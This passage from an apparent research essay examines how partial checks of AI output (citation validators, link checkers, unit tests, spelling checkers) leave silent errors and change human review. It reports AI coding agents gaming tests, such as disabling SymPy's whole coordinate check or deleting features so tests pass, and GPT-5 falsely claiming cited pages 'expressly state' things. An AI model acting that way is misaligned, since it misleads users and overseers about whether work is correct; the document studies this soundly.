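In one example, a passage quotes the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from a decision. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that is not on the page. In about two thirds of its mistakes of this type, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not.

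Most of the citations with altered pages contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words did not appear on the page. A simple text search would have flagged these, although it might also have flagged quotations that the writer had legitimately shortened.

When Verma gave the models stricter instructions, telling them to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the topic, GPT-4.1 caught 66% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 38%, but it also rejected 23% of the correct citations, up from 11%. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected few correct citations under either set of instructions, but never caught more than about half of the wrong pages in opinions.

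False alarms matter because most citations are correct. Suppose 5 of the 100 citations in a document give the wrong page. At the rates GPT-5.4 achieved on court opinions when reasoning at length, it would catch three of the five and also flag about 12 correct citations. A lawyer would have to look up about 15 citations to find three errors, and two would remain.

The errors in Verma's experiment are artificial, and three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Some of the altered citations may still have supported the claim by chance. LLMs that write briefs may also make different mistakes. The experiment still shows that an LLM can pass a citation just because it is on the right subject, which makes the LLM a partial verifier too.

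*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts legal answers and checks them in two ways. A simple program tests whether the draft has the required structure and citations, and an LLM auditor compares every claim with its source. One draft cited a clause about sharing revenue to support the claim that a contract does not address the ownership of intellectual property. The program passed the draft, but the auditor flagged the claim. On 148 claims that two legally trained people had also assessed, the auditor caught 88% of those with too little support, and 80% of its flags were right.

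The system uses these flags only to inform the reader. When Qian and colleagues required the auditor's approval before releasing an answer, the system rewrote almost every draft, and the share of answers with the right conclusion and traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The auditor was accurate enough to show readers where to look, but the rewriting made the answers worse.

### A link checker before and after

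The closest thing to a test of what a validator does to a model's citations comes from Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch. They gave three models a tool that reports whether a link is live, dead or probably invented, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell as follows:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
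| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were broken.

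Rao and colleagues measured only whether links worked, not whether the pages supported the claims, so the experiment does not show what the models did with the claims behind the rejected links. A model might have searched again and found a source that supports the claim, dropped the claim, or replaced the invented source with a live page on the same subject that does not support the claim. All three responses count equally as repairs in the table.

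People make the same kind of repair. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false statements about the law. A program that checks quotations would have found nothing more to test.

Researchers could find out how often models do this by repeating the experiment and having experts check whether the cited sources support a sample of claims, with and without the tool. If the share of unsupported claims fell along with the share of broken links, the tool would be improving the content as well.

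### Were fabricated references already silent?

The general argument depends on the assumption that people would have noticed most of the errors a check removes. This is often false for fabricated references, which don't crash anything and have an author, a title and a year like real ones.

LLMs are good at producing that form. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four older models for references without giving them a search tool. At most 47.5% of any model's references matched a real work. When the researchers asked for only recent publications, the matched share for Claude Sonnet fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, but only 1.5% of its references were dated outside the requested period. As with schema checks, the output met the formal requirement while its content got worse. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing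 education, found that many invented references recombine details of real publications, such as a real title with the wrong authors.

Expert readers also miss untraceable references. Xu and colleagues found 603 of them in 486 papers accepted by leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Not all of these came from LLMs, since the period starts before LLMs were common, but all of them had passed peer review. In their survey of 94 researchers, 76.7% of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of the authors admitted to pasting in reference data without checking it.

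Lawyers have a stronger incentive to look for invented cases, because finding one in an opponent's brief is an easy way to win a point, but they still miss some. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a lawyer copied citations to two nonexistent cases from another brief. The court criticised the opposing lawyers for not noticing. The same firm's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief in the *Flycatcher* trademark case were invented. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never personally checked its citations.

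For readers like these, a registry lookup works like the parity check in computer memory: it turns a silent error into a visible one.

The objection is weaker for dead links, because a reader who clicks on one gets an error message. But many readers never click, and Rao and colleagues found up to 113 links per answer from one deep research agent, far more than most people would open.

### How the argument fares for two kinds of reader

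By Jeong's figures, the three models produced about 35 fabricated citations and about 740 that pointed to the wrong paper. A reader who looks nothing up notices none of these errors, so all 775 are silent. An existence check removes the 35 fabricated citations, which reduces the number of silent errors by about 5%, but the silent share stays at 100% because the reader doesn't notice the remaining 740 either. The check therefore helps this reader only a little, and it does no harm as long as it doesn't change how much the reader trusts the remaining citations.

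A reader who opens every link would have found the 35 without help, along with the more obvious wrong papers, such as the eye study. The general argument holds for this reader. The check saves time on errors they would have caught anyway, and a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to notice. Most of these are papers on the right subject that do not support the claim.

The effect of an existence check also depends on the field and on whether the model can search. Jeong contrasts the biomedical result with a dataset of mathematical research questions in which about 54% of the references were fabricated. The same check would remove more than half of the references there, sparing a reader who looked nothing up a very large number of errors they would not have noticed.

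Court records suggest that fabrication plays a similarly large role, but they are biased towards it. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Errors are recorded only after someone notices them, and invented cases are the easiest to prove. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem widely known, and seven real ones that the lawyers had misrepresented.

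If a model responds to a failed lookup by citing a real but irrelevant case, a reader who checks no citations misses as many errors as before, and a reader who does check takes longer to find the error. A database search exposes an invented case within seconds, whereas a lawyer may have to read an entire decision to see that it does not support the argument.

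## Unit tests

Unit tests can catch content errors that a linter or schema check would miss. The invoice program that skipped the last invoice did not crash, and without the unit test the bookkeeper might well have accepted its total. Premise 2, that people would have noticed most of the caught errors anyway, is therefore weaker for unit tests than for format checks. How much weaker depends on how many wrong programs the tests catch and what kind they miss.

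### How a wrong program passes

Suppose the company asks its agent for a function that finds the largest amount in a list of invoices, and the agent writes this:

```
def largest(amounts):
    biggest = 0
    for amount in amounts:
        if amount > biggest:
            biggest = amount
    return biggest
```

| Input | Right answer | The function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 | 300 | 300 |
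| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 70, 20 | 70 | 70 |
| −40, −15 (two refunds) | −15 | 0 |

The function passes a test suite made up of the first three inputs. Starting from 0 works as long as the list contains a positive amount, and nobody thought to test a list containing only refunds. For that list the function returns 0, which is wrong but looks like any other number. If the agent had started from the first amount instead, the function would have handled refunds but crashed on an empty list, and it would still have passed the same three tests. Tests can therefore miss visible faults, such as crashes, as well as silent ones.

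Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. The three tests here run every line and exercise both outcomes of the `if` condition, so coverage is complete, but the fault remains. Inozemtseva and Holmes, cited in *Silent Success* (2026), measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. After they controlled for suite size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with a suite's ability to detect faults.

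A more direct measure is the mutation score, which *TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses to grade test suites written by AI agents. Researchers plant faults in copies of a program and measure the share of those copies that fail at least one test. A copy of `largest` that starts from 50 instead of 0 would pass all three tests, which shows that none of them uses only amounts below 50.

### Two results from before current models

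Researchers ran into this problem well before LLMs wrote programs. Early automatic program repair systems searched through possible changes, or patches, to a faulty program until they found one that passed its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from three such systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most of the reported patches did not even give the right output on the tests, because of errors in the experiments. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong, and had the same effect as deleting part of what the program did.

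Deleting a feature passes the tests when they include its failure but don't check that the feature works. If the invoice program crashes on refunds, removing all the refund code stops the crash, and no test fails unless one expects a refund to change the total. To demonstrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only deleted functionality. It found at least as many test-passing patches as each of the earlier systems, and a greater number of correct ones.

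Defects4J, a still widely used collection of 835 real faults in Java programs, has the same weakness in places. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, found 59 faults for which deleting a single statement makes every test pass, although the human programmers' fixes did more than delete code. The coding agents in Wynter's study repeated this older pattern when they removed new features to get rid of rule violations.

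Early scores on the 164 HumanEval exercises were too high because a significant amount of wrong code passed the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) showed this with HumanEval+, which adds about 764 tests to each exercise, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). An LLM proposed some of the new inputs, and a program altered them to produce many more. Models' scores fell when these tests were added. A reduced set with 47 times fewer tests was about as effective, which suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than their number.

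The repair systems of 2015 were search programs, and the models of 2023 were much weaker than current ones, so neither result gives a rate that applies today.

### The PatchDiff study

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue report and the project's code from before the developers fixed the issue, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. It uses only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix and leaves out the project's other tests.

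Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, all written by the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of these changed how the web framework Django encodes some of its data, so the existing decoding function no longer matched.

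The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for faults that no developer had written a test for. It compares a patch with the developers' own by finding functions that the patches affect and having GPT-4o-mini write tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. The researchers ran each test 20 times with each patch and counted a difference only if the test passed every time with one patch and failed at least once with the other. By this standard, 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patches.

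It would be a mistake to read 260 as the number of wrong patches. The reference shows one way to fix the issue, and an issue report usually leaves many details open. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

A patch for the plotting library Matplotlib is typical of the uncertain ones. Users could not save certain figures to a file because one component could not be stored. The agent's patch left that component out and kept it empty when the figure was loaded again, whereas the developers' patch kept it accessible. The only request in the issue report was for saving to work, so it is unclear from the report which behaviour is right. Of the four correct patches, two differed from the developers' patches only on inputs the program was never meant to handle, and two differed because the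 developers had changed something unrelated to the issue.

Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the issue but broke something else. Six fixed it only in part, three added unnecessary changes, and two contained plain coding errors. One of the eleven was for the mathematics library SymPy, which in one mode rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The agent's patch disabled the whole check in that mode. The false alarm disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now also accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. Like the program that counted an unreadable delivery charge as zero, it no longer reported a real error.

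Another SymPy patch referred to an exception type that the code never defined, on a path that no test ran. The fault would be visible as soon as a user reached that path. A linter that checks for undefined names, like the one that found `totl` in the invoice program, could have caught it beforehand without running the code.

### How many wrong patches the tests stopped

Wang and colleagues extrapolate from their sample that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which would have inflated the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. That estimate counts every uncertain patch as correct. If all the uncertain patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Both figures also count a patch as correct if neither the wider tests nor PatchDiff flagged it.

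The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong patches that the benchmark's tests stopped. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 877 passed and 623 did not. If all 623 were wrong, along with 11% of the 877, the tests stopped about 87% of the wrong patches. If the uncertain patches were wrong too, the tests stopped about 70%. Some of the 623 were probably correct, which would lower both figures, but the tests still did much more than filter out bad formatting.

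For premise 2, it matters how many of the 623 failures a user would have noticed without the tests, but nobody recorded this. If most would have crashed or plainly left the reported problem unsolved, the tests mainly saved users the trouble of finding out, but if most would have looked like working fixes, the tests removed many errors that users would have missed.

### Different checks find different faults

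Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 39 sources on how to tell whether a patch is correct. From the PatchDiff figures they worked out how far the two deeper checks overlapped:

| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found none |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the wider tests | 45 | 23 |
| Passed the wider tests | 215 | 594 |

PatchDiff missed a third of the 68 patches that the developers' tests showed to be wrong. The developers' tests missed half of the 22 patches that the researchers judged incorrect by hand. The review gives a similar case from older work on 189 patches for Java programs. One test generator, DiffTGen, exposed faults in 27 patches and another, Randoop, in 31. Together they exposed faults in 51 patches, only seven of which were found by both.

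A deep audit can therefore be partial too, so a false acceptance rate based on a single deeper check is probably too low. Human labels do not fully solve this problem. In another dataset that Wu and colleagues describe, new tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and the other six were false alarms.

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) audited tests that experts had written for AtCoder, a programming contest website. They gave five coding agents each problem's statement and one correct solution, and asked them to write new tests. The researchers ran these tests on 20,375 programs by human contestants that AtCoder had accepted. They counted a program as wrong only if its output differed from the answer on which other accepted solutions agreed, for an input that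 the problem's rules allowed. They therefore did not count another 1,094 programs, which failed only on inputs that broke the rules.

At least 906 of the accepted programs, or 4.4%, were wrong. No single agent found more than 597 of them. The official tests were still better overall. They rejected 1,136 wrong programs that tests by Codex, one of the agents, would have passed.

Of the 589 wrong programs that Codex found, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. About 93% of the faults that the experts' tests had missed were therefore silent, although the count leaves out programs that were only too slow. This fits premise 3, which holds that the errors left after checking are mostly silent. It does not show that testing caused this proportion, because Xie and colleagues give no such breakdown for the programs AtCoder had rejected. Contestants also usually run their programs before submitting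 them, and would have removed many crashes then.

Good tests can let very few errors through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 bug fixes by models that passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, but differed from the reference. Four of the fixes (1.85%) were wrong. For models that write whole programs instead of correcting a fault, it cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101. Contest problems state exactly what a program must do, and their authors try to devise inputs that defeat wrong solutions. An issue report in a software project provides neither an exact specification nor such inputs.

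### When the agent writes the tests

A company that gives an agent a new task often has no tests for it, so the agent writes its own. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and the tests. Wu and colleagues report an experiment on 449 software issues in which models first wrote patches and then revised them using generated tests, while the researchers kept other tests hidden:

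| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches passing the generated tests at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, wrong by the hidden tests | 50 | 58 |
| Patches passing after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, wrong by the hidden tests | 64 | 71 |

Revision added 22 passing patches for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained eight correct patches and 14 wrong ones, and GPT-4o gained nine and 13. More than half of the added patches were therefore wrong, a higher share than among the patches that passed at first. As with retries, revision mostly affects the harder tasks, where a passing result is less reliable. The hidden tests can also misclassify patches, and both models are old, so the proportions may differ for current systems.

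### Code that works and is insecure

Ordinary tests are weakest where a program does everything its users want and also something an attacker wants. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* reports 170 silent failures of this kind among 1,030 valid outputs from seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise how LLMs plan, write and review code. Each framework attempted 150 Python tasks, which involved either writing a secure version of insecure code or repairing a vulnerability from a real project. Another 20 attempts produced no valid output.

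The researchers confirmed the failures in three steps:

1. They kept only code that had valid syntax and passed the available functional checks, including any tests that came with the task.
2. They screened this code with the security tool Bandit and with a score that rises when text from a user can reach a dangerous operation. The screening flagged 252 cases.
3. One of them examined every case by hand and dropped 82, for example because the risky code appeared only in a test or because another safeguard made it harmless.

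A second researcher independently reviewed 35 cases and agreed with the first at a rate well above chance. In 39 of the 170 confirmed cases, the agent had built a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent omits a protection that the task calls for | 82 | It keeps a dangerous function call and changes only the code around it |
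| The agent introduces a new vulnerability | 52 | It writes a secret key into the text of the program |
| The agent adds a defence that is too weak | 36 | It restricts access to files with a simple comparison of text, which an attacker can get around |

In one task, a program built an operating system command from outside text. An attacker could add a second command to that text, and the computer would run both. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command the same way. The tests contained only harmless text, so they passed.

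More tests of the same sort would also have passed. Exposing the fault requires a test that simulates an attack, or a check of the code for dangerous patterns, as Bandit does. An ordinary user would have missed the fault even without the tests, but passing them may have made the developers more confident in the repair. The researchers rated 22 of the cases critical.

Asking several agents for a solution would often not have helped, because 107 of the 170 failures came from 26 tasks in which at least three frameworks left the same type of vulnerability. Some frameworks had an agent that reviewed the code, but in the confirmed cases it rarely reported the problem. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, which may explain why they failed alike. The 170 failures in 1,030 attempts do not give a failure rate, because the researchers chose some of the tasks to find more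 examples of rare failures, and the screening could have missed other failures.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail a program that does what the task asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons the company abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

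In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of solving the task. One problem involved a change to the linter Pylint, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another one failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. A task for SymPy described one fault in a function, but its tests came from a fix for three separate faults.

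The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. A model that solved every task as described, but never guessed a hidden requirement, could score as little as 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. The two faults reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix can meet a requirement that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from Django's release notes. Such a pass is weak evidence that the model could have solved an unfamiliar problem.

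OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. The benchmark can therefore reject correct work from some models and accept wrong work from others, and these errors may not cancel out.

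Stricter tests accept fewer wrong patches but can reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified by looking for wrong patches that still passed. According to Wu and colleagues, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed before, or about 20%. But in 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests required incidental details of the developers' own patch, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

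Tests written by LLMs vary in the same two ways. In *QTestBench* (2026), five models wrote tests for programs that run on quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.6's tests accepted 88% of the correct code and caught 80% to 83% of the wrong code, the best detection rate of the five. Qwen3-Coder's tests accepted only 37% of the correct code. A developer who investigated those failures would soon find that the tests were wrong, but an agent told to keep going until the tests pass might make a correct program wrong.

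## How a passed check changes human review

The harm from silent errors depends on how carefully people review an output after it passes a check. In the 100-invoice example, errors cost $360 without the check if a suspicious bookkeeper caught three of the four silent ones. The check leaves three silent errors at $200 each and two visible ones at $10 each. It therefore lowers the cost of errors as long as the bookkeeper still catches, on average, at least 43% of the silent ones, compared with 75% before.

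Some people argue that checks help review because reviewers who no longer have to fix typing mistakes and broken links have more time for the content. Others predict that reviewers will relax because the output looks checked. Even reviewers who stay as attentive as before lose useful clues, because surface faults are often signs of careless work. A reviewer who sees a misspelled supplier name may decide to look at the amounts too, but won't have that clue if a check has already corrected the name.

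### Editing with a spelling checker

Writers have used spelling checkers for decades, so there is more evidence on them than on checks of AI output. A basic spelling checker looks up each word in a dictionary, so it cannot detect a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

In 2005, Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues published an experiment with 33 undergraduate and 32 graduate students. Each student edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The researchers put 15 items in the letter, five each of three kinds, and counted the errors of each kind that remained after editing. They also divided the students at the median of their verbal scores on university admission tests.

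| Item in the letter | Effect of turning the checker on |
|---|---|
| A real error that the software flags | Both groups left fewer errors, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones |
| Correct text that the software flags | Both groups spoiled more correct text by following the advice |
| A real error that the software does not flag | The stronger students left nearly twice as many errors and did no better than the weaker ones |

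The unflagged errors correspond to the silent errors that remain after a partial check. The stronger students could find many of them, since they did so with the software off. Galletta and colleagues think that the software gave these students a false sense of security and that they were glad to avoid the effort. The experiment also cannot rule out that the coloured underlines drew attention away from the rest of the letter. In either case, more silent errors remained after review with the software on, although it had not created any.

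If the bookkeeper's miss rate for silent errors also doubled, from 25% to 50%, errors in the invoice example would cost $320 with the check and $360 without it. But the company pays a clerk $150 to re-enter the rejected records, which would bring the total with the check to $470.

The experiment doesn't show whether a spelling checker improves an ordinary letter. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of item, and a letter with many simple misspellings would benefit much more. Each combination of verbal ability and software setting also had only about 16 students.

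CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* gave more dramatic figures. It reported that stronger students made 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while weaker students made 12.3 without it and 17 with it. Both the report and the published article cover 33 undergraduates, but the article's scoring allowed at most 15 errors per student, so the totals of 16 and 17 must come from a different count. The totals also do not show that students did better on the errors the software flagged.

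*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, a later experiment with 64 college students, found less sign of harm. The students corrected a prepared story and wrote one of their own, with or without a spelling checker. In their own stories, the checker reduced spelling errors but not homophone errors, where a writer uses the wrong word but it sounds like the right one. Errors the software could not detect would therefore have made up a larger share of those remaining, though the paper reported no increase in their number. Poor spellers gained most from the checker when correcting the prepared story, but they were also more likely than good spellers to say they put less effort into spelling when using it.

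### Wrong words in student papers

Two large samples of American student writing show how errors changed after nearly all students switched from handwriting to word processors. Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford analysed 3,000 papers from the mid-1980s. Lunsford and Lunsford (2008) repeated the study in *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* with 877 papers, which volunteers coded in 2006. Misspellings outnumbered every other kind of error by about three to one in the first study but ranked fifth in the second, at 6.5% of all errors. Wrong words ranked fourth in the first study when misspellings were excluded, and first overall in the second.

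| Errors per 100 words | Mid-1980s | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All errors except spelling | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| Wrong words (included above) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Misspellings | about 0.8 | 0.16 |

The first row shows rates reported in the study. The other rates are calculated from its counts and average paper lengths. The early figure for misspellings also assumes that they were three times as common as the next most common error. On that assumption, the total fell by about a fifth, from 3.0 to 2.45 errors per 100 words. Wrong words nearly doubled, but this increase was much smaller than the fall in misspellings.

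Some of the wrong words probably came from the checker. One student who meant "frantic" apparently accepted the suggestion "fanatic", which replaced a misspelling any reader would recognise with a real word that has a different meaning. Others, such as "begging" for "beginning", may have come from a thesaurus or poor proofreading.

Part of the increase comes from a change in counting. The 2006 coders counted some wrong prepositions as wrong words, whereas the earlier study listed prepositions separately. If prepositions are added to wrong words in both periods, the rate rises by only an eighth to a third. This may overcorrect, because the 2006 coders could have recorded a missing preposition as a missing word. The assignments had also changed from personal stories to arguments and research papers, which call for less familiar vocabulary. The second sample also included students writing in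 a second language, whom the first had tried to exclude. The comparison is therefore consistent with spelling checkers leaving wrong words as a larger share of the remaining errors, but it is weak evidence that the checkers made students choose more wrong words.

Writers received no warning about wrong words, but teachers still noticed many of them. In 2006, teachers marked 48% of wrong words, compared with 54% of misspellings and 38% of all errors. A teacher may notice an error without marking it, so these figures don't measure visibility exactly, but they suggest that a wrong word was almost as noticeable to a teacher as a misspelling.

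### Citations and readers' trust

A citation on an AI-generated answer can have the same effect as a passed check, because it suggests that the reader could verify the answer or that someone already has. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the citation has to be relevant to have this effect. Their 303 participants each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and were randomly assigned to answers with no citation, one citation or five. Some of those who saw citations got relevant search results, and the others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

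Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Citations raised the rating by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the net gain over no citations was only about 0.13 points. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so the uncertainty is probably larger than they report, and a gain this small could be due to chance.

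Participants moved the mouse over the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they did this with random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Their trust in later answers did not fall measurably, so irrelevant links seem to have lowered their trust in that answer but not in the chatbot.

Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showing search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. On average, people trusted the answers more when they came with links, and invented or broken links raised trust as much as valid ones. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. These included government policies against inflation but not vaccines or gun control.

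Readers in the experiment responded to the presence of a link, not to its quality. A validator that removes broken links would therefore neither increase such readers' trust much nor take away a clue they had been using. The experiment does not show that people came to believe more false statements, because the text of the answers did not change with the links. Li and Aral also found evidence for the more hopeful prediction, since people who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw an AI answer without them. By contrast, people trusted the answers less when the interface highlighted where the AI had low or high confidence, even though some of the highlighting signalled high confidence.

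In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but the participants felt no need to check them. When participants did check facts, they often went to the same sources as the assistant.

Other experiments have found that citations can make readers more discerning. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gave people claims about data with links to the steps of the analysis and their results. Compared with no explanation, the links made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate. It cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found a similar result for web links in answers to factual questions, especially when the interface also highlighted inconsistencies.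 In *Trust Me on This* by Łajewska and Balog (2026), participants judged which of two answers was more trustworthy, where one was objectively better. Explanations of the sources and factual basis helped participants choose the better answer, but they were also swayed by how clear and useful an answer seemed.

The difference may lie in how easily a reader can reach the evidence. Ding and colleagues' participants had only a web address. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly. They did about as well with the relevant passages as with the full source, and needed less time. An explanation written by an LLM also made judgements faster, but people who received one were less likely to detect errors. An explanation gives the reader more AI output to trust instead of source text to compare with the claim.

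### Reviewing code that has passed its tests

Software projects usually run their tests automatically when someone submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and a reviewer then decides whether to accept it. The ideal experiment would show reviewers the same faulty change with and without a notice that all tests had passed, and count how many found the fault. Recent studies of AI-written pull requests measured other things, and their results are mixed.

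Reviewers say they check AI changes more carefully than human ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they review both. For AI changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human changes, and fewer accepted test coverage as sufficient. The share who would block a change if they still had doubts was 19.4% for human changes and 43.9% for AI changes. Respondents also gave more priority to inspecting the tests and running the code when reviewing AI changes. If reviewers act this way, a passed test does not make them less careful. But the survey measures what people say they do, and someone who describes a careful review may not carry it out late in the day with 20 changes waiting.

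*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which draws on 239 practitioners, found that 77.8% reported an increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. Whether the code was labeled as written by AI or by a person made no statistically detectable difference. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which suggests that the difficulty of judging the content matters more than a general attitude to AI.

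Records of actual reviews look less reassuring than the survey. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews made over seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
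| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The size of the changes stayed about the same. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues interpret the figures as habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences.

Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, and all the agents received updates during 2025. If the code had improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had gained justified confidence would have kept commenting as much as before. But people mostly comment when they find something to criticise, so better code would reduce comments too. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. That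 pattern could still reflect either blind habit or learning which kinds of AI changes are safe. To tell these apart, researchers would have to insert known faults into early and late pull requests and see whether reviewers detected fewer of them over time.

Reviewers freed from routine checking do not necessarily pay more attention to the content. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) examined how people review test code on GitHub, where projects can run checks automatically, and compared the results with an earlier study of the Gerrit review system. Reviewers on GitHub focused more on superficial improvements and less on finding defects or understanding the code. This is the opposite of what we would expect if automated checks let reviewers focus on substance, but the checks may not be the cause, because the two samples differ in period, platform and projects.

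Many changes get no human review at all. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place.

### Eight weeks with one agent system

Wu's personal-assistant agent had unit tests and 827 governance checks, which test whether the code and its settings follow rules set by its operators. The 22 silent incidents got past all of these checks, but people kept reading the output after the checks had passed and caught about 70% of the failures that way.

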